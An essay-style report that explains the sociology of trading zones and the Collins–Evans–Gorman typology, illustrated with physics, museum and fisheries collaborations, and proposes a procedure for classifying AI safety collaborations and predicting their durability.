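# AI safety collaborations classified by the Collins–Evans–Gorman types of trading zone

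## What trading zones are and how the typology sorts them

A trading zone is a setting where groups with different languages and practices cooperate despite problems of translation. The historian of physics Peter Galison introduced the term to explain how theorists, experimenters and engineers built working machines together even though they often could not follow one another's reasoning. Other scholars have since applied it to giant telescopes, nanotechnology laboratories and disputes over water. In 2007 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman sorted trading zones into types by whether the groups were coerced into cooperating and whether they merged or stayed distinct.

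Trading zones are common in AI safety work. Company engineers, government testers, nuclear weapons specialists and lawyers bring different vocabularies to the same AI model or paragraph of law, and outside pressure or temporary funding may have brought them together. Such a collaboration is durable if real exchange continues after the people, funding or outside pressure that began it have changed. If durability varies with the type of trading zone, knowing a collaboration's type could help predict whether it will last.

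### Kuhn's problem and Galison's answer

Galison was trying to solve a problem created by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who treated the great scientific theories as whole languages. On Kuhn's account, a community that shares a paradigm agrees about what exists, how to find out about it and which basic laws govern it. Scientists with rival paradigms have no neutral vocabulary for comparing their claims one by one, because words such as "mass" and "energy" carry different commitments in each paradigm. As Galison puts it in *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), a speaker of "Newtonian" could never say everything in "Einsteinian" without gaps and awkwardness. Translators between French and German have the same trouble.

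Kuhn separated the physics of one period from the physics of the next. Galison found that physics was also divided within a single period. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in twentieth-century physics had their own journals, conferences and preprint networks, which Kuhn used to distinguish scientific communities. Galison's earlier essay *Trading Zone* adds that theorists and experimenters often disagreed about which entities existed and how to demonstrate that they did. If Kuhn was right about language, colleagues in the same laboratory should have misunderstood each other, but mostly they didn't. Galison had wanted to picture science as a stone wall, strong because of its layers, but complained that he had ended up with plywood whose layers were separating.

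Galison found a solution in anthropology. People from very different cultures trade while disagreeing about what the goods mean, or even about what kind of act the trade is. In his example, two parties exchange a salt shaker for a statuette, which may be a religious object to one and an ornament to the other. They only have to agree that the two items can be exchanged. Galison calls this coordination "thin" because it requires agreement about a few actions, without either side having to change its other beliefs.

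Where cultures stay in contact, people often create a shared language. Galison borrowed linguists' names for these languages. A jargon is a handful of common terms, a pidgin is a simplified mixed language for limited use, and a creole is a language full enough for people to grow up in. Galison's example of a scientific creole is biochemistry, which drew on biology and chemistry. Not every jargon or pidgin becomes a creole. Korean-English pidgins from the Korean War disappeared when the fighting ended, and "neutronics", a joint field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build after 1945, largely failed to develop.

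Specialists also learn to speak differently to outsiders. The particle theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook of quantum field theory. The 1964 volume taught experimenters to draw diagrams, assemble an expression from them by set rules, and integrate it. The 1965 volume, for theorists, contained the proofs and the awkward exceptions. Galison calls the experimenters' version "out-talk" and insists that it is not watered-down theory, since some of its calculations are more elaborate than the theorists' proofs.

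### Radar and a disputed number

During the Second World War, theoretical physicists and radio engineers had to build radar together because neither group could do it alone. The engineers routinely replaced each component with an "equivalent circuit", a simpler one with the same inputs and outputs, and ignored internal details that did not affect the result. Julian Schwinger, one of the theorists on the American side, learned to calculate this way while working on microwave devices. After the war he treated colliding particles similarly, and this became the basis of his approach to renormalization, which lets physicists get finite, precise predictions from the quantum theory of electricity and light.

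Galison uses radar to answer the objection that the word "trade" seems to imply a bargain between equals. The physicists controlled the radar programme and had much more prestige than the engineers, yet the engineers' way of working became part of the most abstract theory of the day. Some linguists who study contact between unequal groups have argued that the weaker group often supplies the grammar of a mixed language while the stronger group supplies its vocabulary. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, with the engineers supplying strategies of calculation and the physicists supplying terms, though he offers this only as a suggestive pattern. Besides asking who is in charge, an analyst can look for ways the weaker party may be changing how the stronger one works, even if job titles stay the same.

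The case at the other extreme had no government behind it and no senior partner. Since the late nineteenth century, mathematicians had been counting the independent curves of a given type that fit on a certain kind of surface. The answer for the simplest type was 2,875, and in 1986 a mathematician found 609,250 for the next. Two Norwegian mathematicians used a cheap computer to work on the third and got 2,682,549,425. String theorists got 317,206,375 for the same type by studying how one string scatters off another, and offered to supply several more numbers within hours.

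Neither group could make much sense of the other's methods, but both could see that their figures were different. Then the Norwegians found an error in their program, corrected it, and got 317,206,375 as well. For a moment, Galison says, that one number was the smallest trading zone imaginable. It arguably worked because each side could check the number by its own standards, so the mathematicians could find their mistake without taking string theory on trust. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed, along with a restricted common vocabulary, and within a few years the two sides were discussing how to train students who could move between the fields.

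### The table of 2007

Collins, Evans and Gorman agreed with Kuhn that translating between scientific paradigms is difficult, and thought that Galison had found one solution among several. Their *Trading zones revisited* (2017) extends the problem to "forms of life" of every size, a phrase they take from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch. A form of life is roughly a way of acting and speaking that people pick up by taking part in it. They define a trading zone as any setting where translation between forms of life causes tension. Exchange without this tension is just trade and needs no typology.

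The table sorts trading zones by whether the collaboration is cooperative or coerced and whether the end state is one culture or more than one. Both distinctions appear in the abstract of the 2007 paper, which is on Cardiff University's *Publications* page.

| | The groups merge | The groups stay distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Interlanguage zone: biochemistry | Fractionated zone: boundary objects, interactional expertise |
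| Coerced | Subversive zone: one language displaces the other | Enforced zone: galley slaves |

In an interlanguage zone, the groups develop a new shared language and begin to merge. Galison calls such a language a creole, and Collins and colleagues use his example of biochemistry.

In the galley example, a slave who pulls on a pole in response to punishment and reward may not even know that it moves a ship. The rowing still gets done because the slave master does all the thinking that connects it to the voyage. *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* (2012), a book chapter that summarises the typology, describes the enforced zone as one in which an elite's expertise is a black box to everybody else.

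In a subversive zone, according to the same chapter's summary, one group's language overwhelms the other's. Galison's example of a laboratory set up like a colonial outpost fits, though he was not writing about this type. The laboratory refuses all local materials, machinery and staff and reproduces the practices of London or Paris. He doubts that a pure case has ever existed. Until about the mid-1960s, historians wrote about empire as if influence ran one way, but Galison points out that even slaveholding societies took a great deal from the culture of the people they enslaved. So it seems wise to treat "subversive" as a tendency a collaboration may have, and to look for what the dominant language has absorbed from the other.

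Both axes are matters of degree, and the horizontal one concerns how far the groups finally merge. That outcome is already known for biochemistry. Calling a collaboration that is two or three years old an interlanguage zone is partly a forecast that the groups will merge, and anyone who calls it fractionated is predicting that they will stay separate. Collins, Evans and Gorman (2007) also allow for zones nested inside other zones and for collaborations that change type over time.

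Fractionated zones get their name because the parties share only a fraction of their ways of working. That fraction may be an object or a language.

### A thing in common: the Berkeley museum

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) introduced the idea of a boundary object in a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded and funded the museum because she wanted a record of California's animals before farms and towns replaced them. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted evidence for a theory about how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped to help conservation, university administrators judged the museum by money and prestige, and trappers sold skins. Alexander complained in a letter that it was almost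 impossible to stop trappers from hitting animals on the head, which broke the skulls.

These people never agreed on what the museum was for, and Star and Griesemer argue that they did not need to. One reason is that Grinnell standardised methods but not theory. Collectors had to record the habitat and time of capture in a fixed format, which they could do without any opinion about evolution. The other reason is that the groups shared boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet robust enough that everyone recognises them as the same thing. California was one of these objects. The collectors' maps of the state showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed abstract shaded "life zones" within the same outline.

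Star and Griesemer call this kind of object a coincident boundary because it has the same outline but different contents. They describe three other kinds. A repository, such as the specimen collection, lets people take what they want without negotiating over purposes. An ideal type, such as the concept of a species, is useful to everyone because it matches no single specimen exactly. Standardised forms carry information from scattered sites in a format that does not change. Star and Griesemer did not intend the list to be exhaustive, and the kinds overlap in practice.

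The museum also shows why an institution may need more than one label. Grinnell and the amateurs both cared about preserving California and used the same specimens for different purposes, which makes their collaboration a boundary-object zone. The trappers mostly traded skins for cash and were annoyed by "the little extra care in skinning" that Alexander's side asked for, so that exchange looks more like a purchase to specification.

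Collins and colleagues warn that people use "boundary object" loosely, and they ask for cases where the term explains something. A reasonable test is whether one can name the object and the groups, and say what each group does with the object that the others do not. A document that everybody has merely signed would fail this test.

### A language in common: interactional expertise

The other form of fractionated zone depends on people's expertise, which can be contributory or interactional. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. A 2008 *American Scientist* review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* describes it as enough skill and tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot fully put into words) to take full part in an activity. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language without practising the field. The reviewer describes it as being able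 to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk".

Collins, a sociologist who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, is the standard example. According to *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013), he could discuss the field in depth, understand its jokes, and pass for a physicist under written questioning, but he could not run an experiment or do the mathematics. Gorman's own case is more modest and probably more typical. He co-supervised a student in materials science, asked many questions, visited the laboratory, and learned enough to help decide which experiments the student should do and why. He could not have done any of them himself, and the chapter puts his fluency well below Collins's.

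Language and practice are not always clearly separate. Shannon Conley, a political scientist, joined a genetics laboratory in Vancouver whose members feared at first that she had come to look for damaging information about them. At their urging she learned to copy DNA sequences, and did it so well that a postdoctoral researcher photographed one of her results as a model for others. This skill was a small piece of contributory expertise, and it made the staff more willing to talk to her. In exchange, she taught the postdoctoral researcher some sociology.

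Besides spreading understanding, interactional experts may prevent conflict by keeping groups apart. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied Japanese–Portuguese interpreters who worked on the transfer of steelmaking technology from Japan to Brazil and had to become fluent in steelmaking as well as in both languages. In an article summarised on the Cardiff University page, Ribeiro argues that the language barrier helped, because the interpreters acted as buffers and people whose customs and ideas might have clashed never confronted each other directly. So a collaboration that relies on a few go-betweens can look harmonious partly because most of its members never meet.

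### The four additions of 2017

In the original scheme, every member of each group would learn the other's language, which is difficult to achieve in a large organisation. Collins and colleagues therefore added less demanding arrangements a decade later.

In the ambassadorial model, a group sends one or a few members to spend time with another group, learn its language, and represent its thinking back home. Gravitational-wave physicists did this with astronomers. When the physicists had a possible signal, they wanted astronomers to point telescopes at the source in case it also gave off light or radio waves, and both sides had to agree on when to send an alert. Ambassadors could tell the physicists how astronomers would react to a proposal. In a December 2016 email, one member of the collaboration wrote that "our EM partners would prefer we send out more triggers than less", referring to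 the astronomers who look for electromagnetic signals. Collins and colleagues call this representing rather than translating, because the ambassador predicts what astronomers will say and does not turn astronomy into physics.

Referred expertise works in the opposite direction. A person trained in one community joins another, as former astrophysicists did when they joined the gravitational-wave community, learned its language and acted as emissaries for their old field. The two models differ in whether the person learned the relevant expertise in the original community before the move or in the new one after it. Collins and Gary Sanders had earlier used the term slightly more broadly, in a 2007 article about directors of large scientific projects, who must make technical decisions in sciences where they have never done research and who draw on both interactional and referred expertise to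 do so.

In gravitational-wave physics, both models describe the years before the first detection. Astronomers used to complain that LIGO was only a physics experiment, even though its name ends in "Observatory". The detection made it an observatory, and by 2017 Collins and colleagues could see the communities starting to merge.

In the deliverables model, one party buys a product specified in advance from a supplier who need not understand its purpose. For example, a gravitational-wave team might order a seismometer with a given sensitivity and computer-readable output, installed at a given spot. The installer need not know that there is a detector nearby, or that physicists will use the readings to discard data contaminated by ground vibration.

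Collins and colleagues at Cardiff ran into the limits of the model when they hired a software firm to write a program for their experiments. They expected the firm to adjust as it came to understand the research, but it delivered what the specification said and charged extra for any departure from it. The group ended up employing its own programmer, who became part of the research team. They advise buyers to absorb expertise into their own team rather than purchase it when nobody can fully specify it at the outset. This is directly relevant to contracts to test AI systems, where part of the job is finding out what to test for.

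Collins, Evans and Gorman put deliverables in the enforced cell, next to the galley slaves. They admit that the comparison is brutal. It also strains the typology, because a consultant, unlike a slave, can turn the work down. Neither needs to understand the purpose of the work, but that is different from being under pressure. People who worked on wartime radar were under pressure but understood its purpose, while a contractor who installs a seismometer may be under no pressure and not know what it is for.

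Multidisciplinary projects take the deliverables model further. Many suppliers each contribute a piece, none of them understands the whole, and there is no real trading zone. Somebody has to fit the pieces together, and Collins and colleagues think this manager would need interactional expertise in every discipline involved. Funders usually assume that the pieces will fit together like a jigsaw. Collins and colleagues found examples of the other three additions but are pessimistic about this one.

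### Galison's rival reading

Galison's 2010 chapter treats three of these types as limits of a single phenomenon, in the mathematical sense, rather than as separate kinds of thing. The expression 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) from relativity goes to 1 when a speed *v* is small compared with the speed of light *c*, and grows without bound as *v* approaches *c*. Galison thinks one account of exchange languages should cover the extreme cases, just as this one formula covers both extremes of speed.

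Without rules for combining the things exchanged, a trading zone is reduced to a boundary object, which is a vocabulary list without a grammar, or a trading language frozen at one moment. Algebra and geometry combined into algebraic geometry, for example, whereas the Berkeley specimens never became a discipline. A trading zone becomes a colonial laboratory when the difference in power is so great that the weaker side contributes nothing. Out-talk is speech meant for another group. An interactional expert learns the version practitioners use among themselves, when they chat over lunch without equations or apparatus. Galison finds Collins's argument for interactional expertise persuasive, but he thinks the expert has learned one register of a pidgin.

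Collins and colleagues would presumably reject that last step, because they think the interactional expert learns the practitioners' own language rather than a reduced version for visitors. The disagreement depends largely on the role of mathematics. Galison counts talk without equations as stripped down. Collins, in another of the 2007 articles, argues that mathematics is less central to physicists' understanding than people suppose and that not every physicist needs to be good at it. If so, speech without mathematics may be the ordinary language of the field, and a person who speaks it has learned more than a pidgin. The answer probably differs between fields and between people. Collins, after years of immersion, and Gorman, after parts of two years, were not speaking the same way.

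The disagreement matters less for classifying cases than it seems to. If Galison is right, a document that two groups use separately can develop into a language as people work out rules for combining its terms, and the boundary between types will be blurry. The table is still useful for identifying what holds a collaboration together at a given time, but a prediction shouldn't rest on a case falling just inside one cell.

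### Existing uses in AI safety

A brief web search turned up no published work that sorts AI safety collaborations into the four types, which is weak evidence that none exists. Several writers have used parts of the framework.

The closest thing to a classification of AI safety collaborations by trading zone is *Toward safety case inspired basic research*, a LessWrong post written after the governor of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047. The post proposes using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use, as boundary objects. Applied scientists would build evaluations to support a safety case, basic researchers would take research questions from its gaps, and policymakers would treat it as an element of legislation. A footnote says that the post uses the idea of a trading zone "in much the same way as Collins, Gorman,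 and Evans", but the post does not classify any collaborations. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet make a robust safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, so the proposed boundary object, unlike Grinnell's specimens, is still hypothetical.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* applies the term to the phrase "AI safety", which lets different communities work together on a loose common understanding while each defines safety in its own way. A model that counted as safe under SB 1047 might still fall short of the White House's blueprint for AI, or vice versa. This plausibly explains how members of a broad movement keep talking to each other. It explains less about any one collaboration, where people eventually have to agree on a test or a clause.

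*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociology conference paper, describes the whole field as a trading zone between universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments. It maps co-author networks and finds that researchers with hybrid credentials connect academia and industry. In the 2017 vocabulary, some of these researchers may be ambassadors and others carriers of referred expertise, depending on where they trained, but the paper's abstract does not distinguish between the two.

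### A procedure for classifying cases

The procedure below is this report's own adaptation of the typology to ongoing collaborations. Its verdicts on AI cases are based on analysis of the public record and are not findings of Collins, Evans and Gorman.

1. Could each side refuse, and what would refusal cost? A legal order counts as coercion, and so does a credible threat of one. A fee or some good publicity does not, or every collaboration in the world would be an enforced one.
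2. Does each side understand the purpose of the work? If one side does not and need not, the relation follows the deliverables model, even where that side signed the contract gladly.
3. What passes between them? An object or document that each side uses in its own way points to a boundary-object zone, and a product made to a specification points to deliverables. If people move, ask where they learned their trade, which separates ambassadors from referred experts. If members of one group have come to speak the other's language, it is an interactional-expertise zone.
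4. Are the groups merging? The string theorists and geometers showed the signs to look for: joint papers, common conferences, degree programmes for students who belong to both. If there is merging, look at the vocabulary. Terms and methods from both parents suggest an interlanguage zone, and terms from only one suggest a subversive zone.

The answers will sometimes conflict, as they do for wartime radar. The war made refusal close to unthinkable, yet both groups understood the purpose, methods passed in both directions, and physicists and engineers kept their separate disciplines. By the table, this would be "enforced", the same type as galley slavery, which is a poor fit. Such a case is better described as a fractionated zone under pressure. The type comes from the second and third answers, and the pressure is recorded separately because durability depends partly on what happens when the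 pressure lifts.

If an institution contains several relations, as the Berkeley museum did, each relation gets its own label. Each label also needs a date because zones can change type. According to the 2012 chapter, Collins and colleagues think interactional expertise usually comes before any merging.

Public records also skew the answers to the third question, because agencies and companies publish their agreements and test reports but seldom the conversations in which government testers learn how a company's engineers think. A collaboration that depends on such conversations can therefore easily look, from outside, like one that depends on a document.

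## Two fisheries collaborations and what they suggest about durability

At least two studies have followed a trading zone long enough to show it changing type. Both concern American fisheries, where government scientists and commercial fishers had to agree on the design of fishing gear. Shrimpers still use the device that came out of one collaboration. The other collaboration ended after about five years, when most of its panel resigned.

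A collaboration is durable only if real exchange continues after whatever started it has ended. Exchange is real if something one side contributes can still change what the other side does. This is harder to observe than a committee's name or a signed contract, both of which can remain after the exchange has stopped. A collaboration can also end without failing. For example, Collins and colleagues expected the trading zone between gravitational-wave physicists and astronomers to disappear because the two groups were merging.

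### The turtle excluder device

Shrimpers tow their nets along the seabed for two or three hours at a time, which is long enough to drown a sea turtle caught in one. The US government listed sea turtles under the Endangered Species Act, and in 1976 the National Marine Fisheries Service, which is responsible for protecting them at sea, began looking for a way to stop the nets from killing them. The eventual solution was the turtle excluder device, typically a grid across the narrow part of the net. Shrimp pass between the bars, while a turtle runs into them and leaves through an opening.

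Lekelia Jenkins applied the typology to this case in *The evolution of a trading zone* (2010). She describes an enforced zone between the agency and the shrimping industry that became fractionated and later split in two. Her subsequent paper, *Reducing Sea Turtle Bycatch in Trawl Nets*, gives a detailed history of the agency's engineering that helps explain what drove these changes.

At first the agency designed the equipment itself, and the industry mainly supplied boats to test it on. The agency had legal authority over the shrimpers but lacked their knowledge of nets. Its engineers hung a panel of webbing in front of the net, which reduced turtle captures by only 30% and lost 38–53% of the shrimp. A second panel, sloping backwards into the net, reduced turtle captures by 79% but still lost 15–30% of the shrimp and made the net lift like a wing. When the engineers added weight to hold it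 down, shrimpers on the test boats complained that the net was harder to use. The panel also had to fit each net exactly, but shrimpers routinely raise or lower the mouth of a net to catch different species. The agency gave up on the design in 1981.

The collaboration advanced when the agency adapted a device shrimpers already used. Cannonball jellyfish off South Carolina and Georgia can be dense enough to make shrimping impossible, and for decades shrimpers there had used a grid called a "jellyball shooter" to throw them out. In 1980 the University of Georgia's Marine Extension Service, which works with the state's fishing industry, sent the agency photographs of one. John Watson, who ran the agency's project, and Eddie Toomer, the captain of a contract vessel, independently thought of mounting the grid in a frame. Watson's plastic-pipe version was too fragile and Toomer's steel one was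 too heavy, so the agency combined ideas from both. The combined design released 89% of the turtles with no statistically significant loss of shrimp. After divers noticed that turtles tried to escape upwards, the engineers moved the door to the top and the figure rose to 97%.

This device qualifies as a boundary object because the agency used it to meet its duties to protect turtles, and shrimpers could use it to keep jellyfish and rubbish out of the catch. In 1983 the agency gave it a second name, the "trawling efficiency device", to make it appeal more to shrimpers. Parker (2022), who fished commercially from Brunswick, Georgia, while the agency was introducing the device, mentions both names in an oral history interview.

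In the late 1980s, the agency stopped developing its own design in depth and put more effort into testing and improving devices that shrimpers had invented. To be certified for commercial use, a device had to exclude at least 97% of the turtles that entered the net, a figure based on what the agency's own device could do. The government therefore kept control of the standard and left the means of meeting it partly to the shrimpers.

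Even the tests drew on outside ideas. In 1986 the Georgia extension service showed that one could compare nets with and without a device in the Cape Canaveral ship channel, where turtles were so common that both nets were almost sure to encounter some. When turtles there became scarce, the agency adopted another method based on a Georgia proposal. Divers released young captive-reared turtles into a moving net and counted any that failed to escape within two minutes, later extended to five. Reviewers objected that captive turtles were less fit than wild ones, so the agency exercised the captive ones in ponds.

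The split into two zones is harder to trace, but the later record suggests it may have been between shrimpers who invented and tested devices with the agency and those who simply received a rule. Location seems to have mattered. *Profile and Influence of the Successful FisherInventor of Marine Conservation Technology* describes a "Local Inventor Effect", in which people adopt a technology far more readily near its inventor's home. In one case, adoption of the local invention was 600% higher than that of the next most popular device.

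Georgia is the best example of shrimpers helping to make a device they later had to use. Shipman (2022), who worked for the state's regulator, recalls that the industry had its own device, the Georgia Jumper, before the state required one. *The Role Of Fisher Engagement In The Acceptance Of Turtle Excluder Devices* (2022) calls it a rare case of a conservation tool that is both compulsory and well accepted, and credits shrimpers' part in its design and testing. Parker left commercial fishing to become a marine specialist at the university and run its vessel, the *Georgia Bulldog*. His move is close to a pure case of referred expertise, and it put someone who knew shrimping into a job that could continue when a particular project ended. Parker and Shipman took part in the events they describe, so their accounts may be more favorable to Georgia than an outsider's would be.

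Pressure has lasted much longer in the Gulf. Saving Seafood (2026) carried a report that more than 90% of the Gulf shrimp fishery now complies, which it attributes to outreach, education and enforcement training by federal gear experts. But officers still enforce the rule, so compliance does not show that anyone is learning from anyone else. Voluntary use would not show this either. Krenn, in *Big Challenges, Joint Solutions*, reports that a shrimp captain surprised a room of conservationists and scientists by saying, "if the regulations weren't there, I'd still use it." He was presumably more sympathetic than most, since he had come to the meeting, but his remark suggests that the device could survive without coercion. The agency changed its designs and tests because of what came from Georgia, which is better evidence of exchange.

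Jenkins also changed the typology. She suspected that how easily groups communicate affects how alike they become, since better communication lets through more of the information that can change a culture. She therefore replaced the axis for whether groups merge or stay distinct with one for shared language, starting from none, and marked off a region where conditions are too unfavourable for a trading zone to form. Her axis is easier to use on a collaboration in progress, because an observer can find out today whether engineers and regulators understand each other, but not whether they will eventually become one profession.

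The drawback of the new axis is that it combines fluency and merging, which the original table kept separate. An interactional expert is fluent in a field's language without belonging to the field. If fluency can occur without merging, an analyst needs to record both, and it remains unclear whether either one makes a collaboration last.

### The trawl survey panel

Jenkins called for more case studies, and two researchers supplied one in 2012. They followed the Trawl Survey Advisory Panel, a committee of fishers and scientists. The panel advised the Northeast Fisheries Science Center, part of the same federal agency, on a new net for counting fish. The researchers observed 13 of its 15 meetings between May 2003 and February 2008 and drew on 18 one- to four-hour interviews with more than half of the panel and with other people involved in the fishery. The final quarrel began while their main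 fieldwork was paused, between November 2006 and December 2007, so their account of how it started probably depends more on letters and meeting transcripts than on observation.

The Center had been towing a survey net from the Gulf of Maine to Cape Hatteras since 1963. Its scientists used the catch to estimate how many fish there were, and regulators relied on those estimates. Fishers thought the gear was obsolete and towed at the wrong speed. A Massachusetts captain remembered catching 30 baskets of yellowtail beside a much larger government ship that caught three with the same kind of net. But the scientists had a serious reason to keep the gear. A survey is useful because its catches can be compared from year to year, and new equipment breaks the series unless somebody pays for expensive calibration.

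Some fishers sailed on the survey ship during these years and told the crew what was wrong with the net. The researchers still classify the whole period of some 40 years as having no trading zone, because such comments had no way to affect the survey. In 2001 a commercial boat fished alongside the government ship in a joint project, and the two vessels caught different amounts. The commercial crew made recommendations, the press reported their concerns, and the government abruptly ended the project.

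In September 2002, the Center announced that it had mismeasured the cables between the net and its "doors", the heavy plates that hold the mouth open underwater. A fisher had noticed the error and reported it, but the Center took two years to confirm it. The affair became known as "trawl gate". Members of Congress applied pressure, and for about three months the scientists had to discuss the survey with fishers.

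The researchers call this an enforced zone, although it's nearly the reverse of the galley, since the party under pressure was the one with authority. That matters for durability because a powerful party can return to its old habits when the pressure lifts, which a weak party often can't do.

Once the anger had died down, the survey became a boundary object. A commercial vessel took part in a cruise to measure the effect of the error, and fishers discussed the results with scientists at a workshop that October. Two scientific reviews found that the bad cables had made no difference to the survey's results. The Center might have closed the subject then, but the agency was also building a new research ship, the *Henry B. Bigelow*, which needed new gear. This gave the two groups a practical job that both wanted done well.

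The Center appointed the panel to help with it. The members included fishers, regional council members, academic scientists and two of the Center's own scientists, and the chair and vice-chair were fishers. Most members had worked on joint research before. The panel was an interactional-expertise zone because the scientists knew enough about nets to talk to fishers, and the fishers could follow and contribute to a technical meeting on fish stocks, though they couldn't have done the assessment themselves. The fishers even agreed to design a net that would not catch too many fish, which went against their trade, because the survey crew had to weigh and measure the catch between tows. Three gear manufacturers that normally competed worked on the design together.

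The first serious breakdown came in December 2005. The Center worried that the panel's net would need constant adjustment and be hard for the crew to repair, so it told the panel that it was going to test a simpler version. Nobody had consulted the manufacturers. The fishers predicted that the simpler net would not open high enough, but some of them told the scientists to test it anyway. Tests in February 2006 proved the fishers right, and the Center dropped the idea. At the next meeting, the two sides settled the argument in about an hour.

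The researchers describe this episode as closer to a subversive zone, because the scientists' views and culture had taken over the process. That label seems a little strong, since the fishers kept their own standards and the result of the test changed what the Center did. The episode looks more like a lapse in an interactional-expertise zone that could still correct itself.

By February 2007 the Center and both regional fishery councils had adopted the panel's net. That summer the chair and vice-chair went aboard the new ship for trials. The doors the panel had recommended worked badly in deep water, so they and the scientists tried others until they found a type that worked. In August the chair told one of the councils that nobody was happier than he was.

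Two months later he reported that the Center, without informing the panel, had told the manufacturer to add 200 pounds to the doors. The Center replied in November that it had written to him and the vice-chair about its choice of doors, and that it wanted the collaboration to continue. Most industry members stayed away from the February 2008 meeting. In March the Center chose a completely different door. By April most of the panel had resigned, and the chair resigned in June.

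The net survived this, and for a while so did the panel's name. In November 2007 the panel still had a chair, members and a letter from the Center praising its work. The collaboration would have looked healthy to anyone judging from the paperwork, although the exchange was already failing.

### Why a shared language did not save the panel

The fishers objected to how the equipment was chosen as well as to the equipment itself. The chair conceded that "this might be the perfect door for that boat and that net", but said that nobody had shown him or the committee the data behind the choice. The scientists had also made the decision elsewhere and announced it afterwards, as they had with the simpler net. The panel had recommended two kinds of bottom gear, to suit the different seabeds of New England and the Mid-Atlantic, but the Center chose one.

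Both sides agreed that the panel was advisory but understood the word differently. The Center seems to have taken it to mean that the scientists would listen and then decide, since they were responsible for the survey. The fishers accepted that they had no final say, but as the chair put it, "it can't be all their side." They expected to see the evidence and take part in the discussion until the decision was made.

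The fishers' fluency probably made this worse. They had learned to judge a survey by its consistency and standardisation, and to expect openness about data, as scientists do. They then asked for the data, as a colleague would. A contractor who installs a seismometer for a physics experiment won't be insulted if nobody shows him the results, but someone who has spent four years learning to interpret them may well be.

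This is a problem for the idea behind Jenkins's axis. Exchange stopped even though the panel had a shared language and the fishers had moved some way towards the scientists' values. A shared language lets people work together without giving either side a reason to do so.

The Center's position was defensible. US law requires the government to base fisheries policy on the best available science, and a survey that appeared to belong to the industry would have had credibility problems of its own. The Center also had to meet deadlines for the new ship. It explained its choice of door in a letter and believed it had followed the panel's advice. The researchers say its staff probably had good reasons. They conclude that a highly collaborative project with only advisory power "carries the seeds of its own demise", because people who take part come to expect a share in decisions that the institution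 cannot give away.

Another possible explanation is that the Center no longer needed the fishers as much. In 2002 it had to satisfy Congress, and in early 2006 it still needed the panel and the regional councils to endorse a net. By 2008 it had that endorsement, and only the trawl doors were left to settle. On this account, the underlying problem was the fishers' loss of leverage, and the secrecy followed from it.

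The two breakdowns also differ in what evidence the two sides shared. In 2006 a test at sea gave both sides an answer they accepted, much as a single number did for the string theorists and geometers. In 2008 the fishers had not seen the Center's analysis. One case can't show which difference mattered more, but it suggests looking at who still needs whose approval as well as how well people understand each other.

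### Crises and exchange languages that died

The researchers were struck by how quickly the scandal opened the survey to outsiders after 40 years in which little had happened. They suggest that trading zones emerge when a crisis or other challenge to the existing order forces those in power to let others in. If so, trading zones would tend to begin as enforced ones.

This seems too general. Nobody had to force Georgia's shrimpers to build jellyball shooters, and Galison says separate ambitions drove the string theorists and geometers, with no demand from the state. The cases better fit the narrower claim that a crisis can open a zone that one side has been able to keep closed. The crisis may not keep the zone open for long. In the trawl case it lasted months, and the need to equip a ship then kept the parties together for years.

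Exchange risks stopping when the circumstances that prompted it end, as happened with the Korean War pidgins. The joint field of neutronics also came to little, and an earlier attempt to join Newtonian mechanics to physiology did not last beyond the eighteenth century. Galison calls this attempt "iatrogenics", though historians usually call it iatromechanics.

Galison gives each of these examples only a sentence or so. Only the Korean pidgins are clear evidence that a language can die because people no longer need it, since they had a real use and lost it. The founders of the two sciences hoped that others would join them, but too few did, which suggests that enthusiasm among founders is not enough.

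Wartime radar is a more mixed case. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* uses the Radiation Laboratory, where American physicists and engineers developed radar, to argue that such a project practically requires its participants to create a shared language. The laboratory closed after the war, but Julian Schwinger took the engineers' methods of calculation back into theoretical physics. By the definition of durability, that exchange ended, since the engineers no longer shaped his work. But it left something valuable behind, as the trawl panel did with its net, so a collaboration may have been worthwhile even if it was short-lived.

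Galison leaves open why some trading zones succeed and others fail. He mentions Boyd Fuller's research on water disputes in California and Florida. In the Everglades, early meetings between regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers "exploded", but the parties later negotiated over a limited set of recommendations without giving up their values. Galison says it would be powerful to understand why this works in some disputes and not in others.

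### What to expect from each type

Collins and colleagues' classification does not include a theory of how long each type of trading zone lasts. The expectations in the table are inferences from a handful of cases, and scholars are probably more likely to write up a collaboration if something dramatic happened to it. The table lists the deliverables model separately from the enforced zone because payment is not coercion.

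| Type | What sustains it | What ends it | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced zone | Continuing outside pressure | The pressure lifts before the reluctant side has found its own use for the work | The reluctant side does what the order requires and nothing else |
| Deliverables model | Payment, and a need that the buyer can specify | The need outgrows the specification, or the buyer hires its own experts | Arguments about what the contract covers |
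| Boundary-object zone | Each side's own recurring need for the object | One side stops needing it or takes control of it | One side produces a new version alone |
| Interactional-expertise zone | Fluent people who can still influence decisions | They leave, or others make the decisions elsewhere | Fluent people hear of decisions afterwards or cannot get the data |
| Interlanguage zone | Newcomers who learn the shared language as their own | The founders disperse before anyone has replaced them | Only the founders use the new terms |
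| Subversive zone | The dominant side's control of money, access or standards | The weaker side leaves, or has nothing distinct left to contribute | Objections count only in the dominant side's terms |

The outside pressure behind an enforced zone can be three months of scandal or several decades of turtle protection. A statute backed by inspectors can last much longer than public embarrassment, so some enforced zones may last a long time. Any exchange beyond the required minimum is likely to be fragile unless the reluctant side comes to want it, as some shrimpers did once a turtle-protection device also got rid of their jellyfish.
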